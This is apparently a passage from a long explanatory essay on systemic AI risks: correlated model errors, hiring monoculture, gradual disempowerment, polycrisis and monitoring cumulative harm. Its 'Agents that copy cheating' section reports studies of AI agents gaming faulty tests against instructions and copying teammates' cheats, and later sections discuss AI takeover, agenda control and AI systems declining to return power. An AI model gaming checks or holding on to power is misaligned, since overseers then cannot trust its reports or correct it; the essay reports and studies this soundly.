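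The strongest reply is that developers keep the old text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed later in 2024 that the result changes if each generation trains on the original human data plus all earlier synthetic data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds one unit of error per generation, so the tenth has ten units. If the data accumulate, the added errors are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which sum to at most π²/6, or about 1.64 units. Experiments with language models were consistent with this.

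Dohmatob and colleagues answered that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But their result applies to unfiltered synthetic text, and AI developers filter for quality. AI models have also kept improving rapidly since 2024, while the amount of AI-written text online has grown. Meng builds model collapse into the theory of cognitive debt by assuming that AI gets worse as people use it more, but so far AI has improved as use has grown.

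Model collapse is also a poor guide to what happens to people. Kallel and El Louadi treat the resemblance as only an analogy, since a model loses rare facts through sampling, while people stop contributing because their incentives change. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues offer a theory closer to the human case in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They find that an AI system that pools information for a whole population can reliably improve what people learn only if it updates slowly enough.

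Keeping the old human text protects a model against forgetting but adds nothing new. An archive of programming questions from 2022 contains no answers about software released in 2026. Those answers have to come from programmers who publish their solutions, from private chats that AI companies collect, or from AI systems that can run the software to find them.

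## Many deployments of a few models: shared errors and copied behaviour

Deployers that rely on the same few models tend to make the same errors. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

Suppose 20 employers screen applicants with software, and each wrongly rejects a good applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 reject the same good applicant is 0.1^20, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all 20 use one model that gives them the same answer, the chance is 10%.

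| Separate models among the 20 employers | Good applicants rejected everywhere, per 1,000 | Good applicants rejected at least once, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Practically none | 878 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 410 |
| 2 | 10 | 190 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, a good applicant gets two wrong rejections on average, and an employer that checks its own decisions finds the same 10% error rate. Most good applicants do better under the single model, since 900 in 1,000 are never wrongly rejected, but every employer wrongly rejects the other 100. Someone would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next to notice this.

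### A more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can lose from monoculture too, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own assessors or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

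Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. A firm's own assessors rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60%. The chances of the other rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own assessors | Rival uses the algorithm |
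|---|---|---|
| Its own assessors | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both choose it, both end up slightly worse off, with 6.18 each instead of 6.21, much like the 1,000 deployers who all adopted. When the rankings are independent, the second firm often hires a good candidate whom the first overlooked. The best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time if both firms use their own assessors and 12.7% of the time if they share the algorithm.

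The result needs two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list must be better, on average, than the second. An independent ranking is then worth more to the second firm than the next name on a shared one. The second firm must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. Either can fail in other standard models, and in one of these sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The result also requires that the algorithm not be too much better than the assessors, because a nearly perfect algorithm helps both firms even if they share it.

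The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small, about 4% in one with two firms and less than 0.2% in one with three. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model of hiring that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss would be hard to notice, because nothing visibly breaks.

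### How often different models make the same mistakes

Buying from different AI companies protects less against shared errors than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

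Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A common formula converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

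n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three it gives 1.4, so their agreement is worth much less than three separate opinions.

This matters when a deployer uses one model to check another. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined 15 open models, reading their judgements from their internal activity, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36, and about 3.3% at 0.26. In the study's measurements, choosing a checker from another family made proportionally even less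 difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them, and a second method of reading the models gave a slight difference in the opposite direction. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family, so a deployer should not choose a less accurate checker just because another company made it.

Majority votes have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 companies and found that all of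 them failed on 5.2% of questions. A statistical model that allowed for correlated errors had predicted 2.3%.

How much two models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude and a Gemini model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used other tasks and measured departures from the expected response. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although several other models were closely alike. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the overlap, because accurate models will appear to err together whenever the answer key is wrong. It is well established that models share many errors, but a figure from one test is a poor guide to how much their errors will overlap in another use.

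### Four million job applications

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics that assessed applicants by how they played a set of online games. The software recommended against about 42% of applications, and employers very likely rejected most of those.

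Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers, but their results were still linked because pymetrics reused their game scores for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because they ignore that some positions rejected far more people than others. The researchers allowed for these differences and still found more people with no recommendation than chance would explain.

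Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the rejections were consistent with the firms deciding independently. The economists had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, so recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the real applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

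Applicants who were rejected from every position they applied to might still have been recommended for others. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

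Combining the records of many employers also hid differences by race. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants. US regulators may investigate when that ratio is below 80%. When the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio was significantly below 80% in about 11% of positions.

There is less evidence from other markets. Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that German petrol stations in areas with two or three competitors raised their profit margins after adopting pricing software, but only where all the stations had adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing, and the stations may have used different products. The study is evidence that widespread adoption can weaken competition, but it has little bearing on shared errors. In lending, the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale have argued that methods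 of assessing credit converged and then failed together when the economy worsened. This is a plausible explanation of one crisis, but they did not measure how much the convergence added to the losses.

### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the dangers are smaller than critics suppose, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. Their main reply is that monoculture changes who is out of work more than how many are. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Firms that all want the same candidate cannot all hire her, so most have to go further down the list. The people left out under separate rankings might also be just as deserving as those left out under a shared one.

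This is a good answer where the number of places is fixed, but it does not apply to a patient who wants a second opinion on a scan, because that patient is not competing for a place. If both hospitals use the same model, the second opinion may repeat the first one's mistake.

Some applicants benefit from monoculture. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and found that when all firms used the same model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because they could choose among several offers. Sending out many applications also helped less, which benefits people who have little time to apply. The firms did best when each used one of the latest models from five AI companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

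A shared model is also easier to inspect and correct. Once a vendor finds a bias, one repair can reach every employer, whereas separate systems may each need their own investigation. But a faulty change is also more damaging when it reaches every user. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system may stop showing an unusual candidate to anyone after the first few recruiters pass over them, so nobody learns how well the candidate would have done. Each separate system provides another chance to learn this. In simulations, separate systems were better at identifying the best options, though a shared system that pooled all their information did about as well. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a system at a reasonable cost.

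### Agents that copy cheating

Models can also come to behave alike by copying one another. This has become more likely as firms deploy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) in teams whose members build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with about 20,000 agents in 17 preregistered experiments, with the designs and predictions recorded beforehand.

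Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

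The record gave agents a working method and a sign that the system allowed it, and both seem to matter. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Not all of this was copying, because 11% of a network is far more agents than the planted cheater's six neighbours, and a separate experiment found that agents sometimes cheated after seeing honest teammates fail. The final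 share was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

How often agents copied a cheat depended heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9% with none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A firm that runs a whole team of agents on one model could therefore see very little copying or a great deal, depending on which model it chooses.

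These experiments are strong evidence that an accepted cheat causes more cheating in teams like these, because Vaid could change one line of the record and leave everything else the same. They do not show how often this happens in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass, though in ordinary work it usually can. All the tasks were programming problems, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

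It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Competing firms rarely let their agents read each other's records, so copying would presumably spread most easily within a company or through public code.

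### What tests of a single model leave out

Developers usually test a model before releasing it, and many AI rules rely on these tests. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such testing is becoming less adequate as more of what AI can do depends on things outside the model, such as the tools and computing power people give it. They add that wide use has "diffusion effects", the combined results of many deployments and the interactions between them. Their examples are a subtle flaw that appears everywhere because one model dominates, and a failure that cascades through AI agents in financial markets.

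A test of the model cannot reveal such effects. In the hiring example, a developer would measure the same 10% error rate whether one employer or all 20 used the model, but the harm to a rejected applicant depends on how many other employers use it. Similarly, anyone who tested gpt-4.1 without showing it an accepted cheat would have found 9% cheating and had no reason to expect 86% when it was shown one.

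Goemans and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents together and giving agents identifiers so that people can trace what each one did. They discuss diffusion only briefly, without new data, and acknowledge that even its current extent is hard to establish. Part of the work can be done with existing data, though. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors largely from answers that public leaderboards had already collected to rank individual models, but the leaderboards don't record how many employers, hospitals or banks use each model.

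## Decisions handed to AI one at a time

A company that uses the same model as all its rivals can still overrule it, but after a while it may see little reason to. A manager who has accepted the software's choice of supplier fifty times in a row stops studying the suppliers, and the following year lets the software place the orders too. Each step saves time and does no visible damage. Some researchers fear that millions of such steps could lead to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

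*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in its title. It describes a catastrophe in which every AI system may do exactly what its deployer asked, whereas most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a system that turns against the people who made it.

### The argument in five steps

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This is an observation about the past and present, though researchers dispute how much the need matters.
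2. AI makes people less necessary. It already does part of many jobs. That it will do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people is a forecast.
3. Those who hand work to AI gain, and those who refuse fall behind. Many deployers do gain already. That competition will eventually remove everyone who refuses is a forecast.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. History offers examples of such links, but their operation through AI is mostly a forecast.
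5. People may be unable to win their influence back. This is a forecast, and it has no precedent.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the influence people have simply because institutions cannot run without them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending about 70% of demand. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order.

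Suppose a government raises 1,000 in tax, 800 from people's work and spending and 200 from AI-run companies. If a tenth of the people stop working and spending in protest, the government loses 80, or 8% of its revenue. If only 100 of the 1,000 comes from people, the same protest costs it 1%, and it can more easily ignore the protesters.

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that depend less on their citizens and so are freer to disregard them. But Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on citizens probably helps keep governments responsive, but well-established institutions may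 last a long time without it.

Deployers have several reasons to hand over work to AI. AI may make faster and better decisions, and a company can copy a system much faster than it can train a person. Employers owe payroll taxes and a minimum wage for workers but not for software. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the handover more likely. Like the herdsman, each deployer does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

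Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which the state might protect people from the economy, or culture might restrain the state, can also spread damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Attempts to limit the damage can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on the state for that income while the state no longer depends on them.

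Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, select and spread most of what people read could keep such ideas going without human followers.

The outcome could at first be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats even the milder outcome as an enormous loss and says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either.

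*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough. A town that relies on software to run its buses would not qualify if it could hire dispatchers again next year.

### Slow drift, sudden collapse and polycrisis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to disaster, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the usual "decisive" one, in which an extremely capable AI system causes one abrupt catastrophe.

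Her example is a fictional world in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This society does not survive the blackout, though a healthier one might have.

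Bales (2025) argues more broadly in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they will cause or amount to a catastrophe. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, wealthy people can shield themselves from the harms and so do little about them, and disinformation can prevent agreement on what is wrong.

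Suppose cyberattacks and job losses would each cause 20 units of damage, but a working government can halve both, bringing the total to 20. If disinformation adds 5 units of its own and paralyses the government, the total rises to 45.

| Argument | What builds up | How it ends | Life shortly before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Work and decisions in the hands of AI | Influence drains away, with no trigger needed | Possibly prosperous and orderly |
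| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Disruptions that leave society fragile | A trigger brings collapse | Distrustful, unequal and unstable |
| Polycrisis (Bales) | Harms that weaken the response to other harms | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to many AI systems, or an AI takeover | Institutions that cannot keep up |

The polycrisis argument partly includes gradual disempowerment, because Bales's "systemic control loss" also happens when competition pushes people to delegate decisions to AI. But the polycrisis argument allows other outcomes too, including one in which a few people keep all the power.

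If societies recovered quickly from a series of AI-related shocks, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would look weaker, but that would not rule out gradual disempowerment, because people could still be losing influence between the shocks. Economic growth does not rule it out either, which is one reason gradual disempowerment is so hard to measure.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread fast, but it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse because most economies recovered. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

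### Who can settle a matter

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, offers a more exact way to describe such losses. It starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

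Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many people and AI systems belong to them. They identify three ways in which AI reduces human agency:

- Disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in the decision.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- Agenda control: AI systems determine which options people get to consider.

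On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. Disenfranchisement occurs if two members leave and nobody replaces them. The smallest decisive group then shrinks from three to two, since any two of the remaining three members can settle a matter.

Suppose the board gives the two empty seats to AI systems. Winning again takes three votes, and there are again ten minimal coalitions, but their members have changed.

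| Board | Three people | Two people and one AI | One person and two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people and two AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The size of the smallest coalition has not changed, so tracking only that would miss the difference. The three people can still win without any AI vote, but only if they all agree.

If both seats run on the same model and always vote together, they need only one of the three people to vote with them to win. If each person independently has an even chance of voting either way, the two seats lose only when all three people vote against them, which happens one time in eight.

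Finally, the board lets AI narrow the ten suppliers who want a contract to a shortlist of three. Ten suppliers form 45 pairs, and only three of those pairs are on the shortlist. When the three people agree, they can still decide between any two shortlisted suppliers, but they have no say over the other 42 pairs. If they would all have preferred a supplier that the AI left out, they may never find out.

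Control over the order of votes can be enough to decide the outcome, even when every option stays on the list. Suppose the three people rank suppliers A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the two AI votes cancel out. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the board compares two suppliers and puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the supplier even though people cast the deciding votes.

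Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nobody outside it can affect any outcome unless its members disagree. But a human board that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, its full membership. The number of coalitions is therefore of little use without a record of who belongs to them.

The metrics work best for formal decisions with known members and rules. An AI adviser that persuaded all five members without voting or hiding any options would leave the coalitions unchanged. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests broader warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. These signs are ambiguous too, since a low override rate may only mean that the system is usually right.

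### How much people delegate now

Much of the available evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own model, Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that, in the company's first study of how people used Claude, Claude worked with the user in 57% of cases and carried out the task directly in 43%. Anthropic's March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) found that collaborative use had risen slightly since its previous report, both in the chat product and among businesses that build Claude into their own software, so use had not moved steadily towards full delegation. An earlier Anthropic report found more collaboration in countries where more people used Claude, though these countries differ in many other ways.

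Programmers have been giving AI longer assignments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, a programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across new versions of the model, which suggests that the models could already handle more freedom than people were giving them. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have still been supervising it, but in a different way.

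People also expect to delegate much more. In an Anthropic survey of some 9,700 Claude users, about half said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, and 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of their work within a year (Enterprise DNA, 2026). The figures for all workers are presumably lower, since the respondents already use Claude.

None of these figures measures who makes the important decisions. Having an AI system translate a letter on its own counts as full delegation, though the person who asked for it has lost no influence. Someone who discusses a choice with Claude at length counts as a collaborator, even if Claude proposed every option, which would be agenda control in the RAND model.

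Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring lost influence, though only over people's own lives. They used privacy-preserving software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Risks were more frequent when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

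Among conversations that users gave feedback on, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, because the kind of people who give feedback may also have changed. Users rated the riskier conversations above average, so their immediate satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Two of its co-authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they distinguish the problems that the two papers describe. A person who sends a message that AI wrote can write the next one themselves, while a population that institutions no longer need may have few ways to regain influence. They propose that the problems are linked because workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while the people in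 them defer too much, important work may stop reflecting human values even though people still appear to be doing it.

### Does delegation always cost influence?

People have long delegated to lawyers, accountants and elected representatives, often to get more of what they want. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines a huge legislature where each person is represented by an AI system that learns their political views and asks for their instructions on the issues they care about most. People with no time to follow politics might then have more say than they do today.

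This is a good reason not to count every delegated task as a loss. But a proxy could influence its owner's views or decide which questions to bring back to them. And an accurate vote would not restore the power people would lose if the state stopped needing their work and taxes. The personal benefits Boudreaux describes are real, but people could enjoy them and still lose influence over society as a whole.

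A different objection is that existing institutions may serve people less well than the argument assumes. Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect independent of the wishes of the wealthy and interest groups. Other political scientists answered that the middle class and the wealthy agreed on about 90% of those proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway.

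Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions satisfy people to some degree. If institutions satisfy people only a little, people have less to lose but also weaker means of defending what they have. Even a government that ignores its voters currently needs many of them to be healthy and educated enough to work, and AI could remove that need.

### Is competition strong enough?

The argument also assumes that those who refuse to delegate will eventually disappear. How soon that happens depends on how large an advantage delegation brings. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while the other hands its decisions to AI. After 20 years, the human-run company still has about 40% of their combined business if the AI-run one grows by 5% a year, but only about 3% if it grows by 23% a year.

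A small advantage therefore leaves decades to change course, and some organisations face little competition anyway. A town council, for example, does not go bankrupt because the next town processes planning applications faster. Programmers also gave Claude Code less freedom than it could handle, which suggests that the pressure to delegate fully was not yet irresistible. But they may have needed time to learn what the tool could do, and the pressure should grow as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be especially strong between states, which may fear that a rival will gain a military advantage from AI.

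### Can people take decisions back?

If AI systems reliably obey their owners, shareholders can dismiss an AI manager and a parliament can remove AI from the courts. Humans would then keep control, though possibly only a very few of them. For most people, this might differ little in practice from an AI takeover. Bales treats such a concentration of power as a catastrophe in its own right.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why even a determined attempt to reverse course might fail. AI systems that held the power would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of connected decisions would be expensive. The loss of skills and the expense could cause trouble long before any AI system could refuse.

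Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people are unlikely to wait that long. He argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out most of the resistance that disruptive technologies usually provoke. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the machine-breakers did. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so a single worldwide path seems unlikely.

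Jedlička somewhat overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. But resistance matters a great deal. Suppose that each year people hand over 10% of the decisions they still make. If they never take any back, AI eventually makes nearly all of them. If they also take back 5% of the delegated decisions each year, AI's share levels off at two-thirds, or at half if they take back 10%.

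The forecast of an irreversible loss holds only if people also become less able to take decisions back. If the 5% shrinks by a tenth every year because people lose skills and bargaining power, AI's share rises towards 100%. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a decline, partly because governments could use AI to predict and suppress protest. Current figures on AI use are too recent to show whether the decline has begun.

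Past resistance gives only limited reassurance. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a backlash against AI might entrench those in power if they suppressed it. He also warns of survivorship bias: societies have often corrected course in time, but none has yet had to do so with AI systems more capable than its people.

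## Detecting a cumulative harm before it is obvious

People could lose skills or bargaining power for years without any event that would make the news. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of gradual harm to one person. Someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer reading the replies one at a time would have no reason to object. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot keeps confirming the same story, and the person finds it harder to consider any other.

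### Harms without an incident

Developers usually look for harm by sending a model test prompts and grading its replies. Once the model is in use, incident databases collect cases in which something went wrong. The public AI Incident Database depends on submitted reports, mostly news stories. The OECD defines an AI incident broadly enough to include a series of events, but somebody still has to notice the series. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of a hiring system that always ranks certain applicants a little lower, which can do as much damage over time as rejecting them outright but leaves no single decision to complain about.

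Li and colleagues call this blind spot trajectory neglect, which they define as underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use, because safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. One cause is that gradual harms are less salient. People can picture an engineered virus, and an engineer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record. Gradual harms are also hard to attribute. If a person becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, or the loneliness may have led the person to the chatbot. The third cause is that these harms are harder to measure. An output test has a clear target and anyone can repeat it, while researchers studying users have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, and the average result may hide a group that is doing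 badly.

The paper argues a position and offers no new data, so it does not establish how much harm developers are overlooking. It is hard to dispute its narrower point that a clean output test supports a claim about outputs but not about the effects of months of use. Repeated use is not necessarily harmful, since it can also teach or comfort people, so anyone who suspects a cumulative harm has to say what would count as one and then look for it.

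### A monitoring system, step by step

Suppose a country has 80 breast-screening centres, where 600 doctors look for cancer in X-ray images. The centres are about to introduce AI that marks suspicious areas, and the health service wants to know whether the doctors will lose skill.

Detection begins with naming the shared stock, in this case doctors' ability to find cancers without AI. Patients at every centre depend on this ability when the software fails or misses a tumour, and new doctors learn it from experienced ones. With a vaguer name, such as "trust in medicine", nobody would be sure what to count.

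The next step is to measure that stock directly, by giving each doctor a yearly test without AI on 60 old images whose correct diagnoses are known. The number of cancers found in daily work would be a poor measure, because AI could keep it high while the doctors' own skill declined. Such a test is feasible, since doctors who read breast scans for Britain's National Health Service already judge sets of 60 test cases in a scheme called PERFORMS.

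Every doctor then takes the test before the AI arrives. This provides a baseline, which officials lacked when they surveyed American soil in 1934. Two rounds of testing are better than one because they show how much scores change from year to year without AI.

The centres also record the share of images on which they use AI, the product and version, and whether doctors see the AI's marks before or after forming their own opinion. Denmark can compare antibiotic use with resistance only because it records both. Suppose doctors who use AI on 80% of images lose 4 percentage points on the test. Those who use it on 20% would lose 1 point if the damage is proportional to use, but nothing if it begins only above 50%. Comparing centres with different amounts of use can help to show which pattern is right. According to the *forever chemicals* essay, US regulators have argued for decades about the same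 question for low doses of chemicals and radiation, where the assumed relationship between dose and harm can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude.

A comparison group separates the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. For example, a health service could draw lots to give half of its centres AI now and the other half in two years.

| Cancers that doctors find without AI | Before | Two years later | Change |
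|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with AI | 86% | 81% | −5 points |
| Centres still waiting | 85% | 83% | −2 points |

The centres still waiting for AI lost 2 points, perhaps because the later test was harder, so AI probably accounts for about 3 of the 5 points lost at the centres that had it. The health service has to make this comparison early, because once every centre has AI there is no group left to compare against.

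Comparing centres works here because a doctor's skill mostly stays with the doctor, but it fails when the harm spreads to everyone. In the first worked example, once half of the 1,000 deployers had adopted AI, each adopter stood at 0 and each non-adopter at −10. Comparing them would have shown that adoption was worth 10, but not that the deployers had lost 5,000 in total. To detect such a harm, researchers have to compare whole communities that do not share the same stock, such as separate regions, and there are usually few of these.

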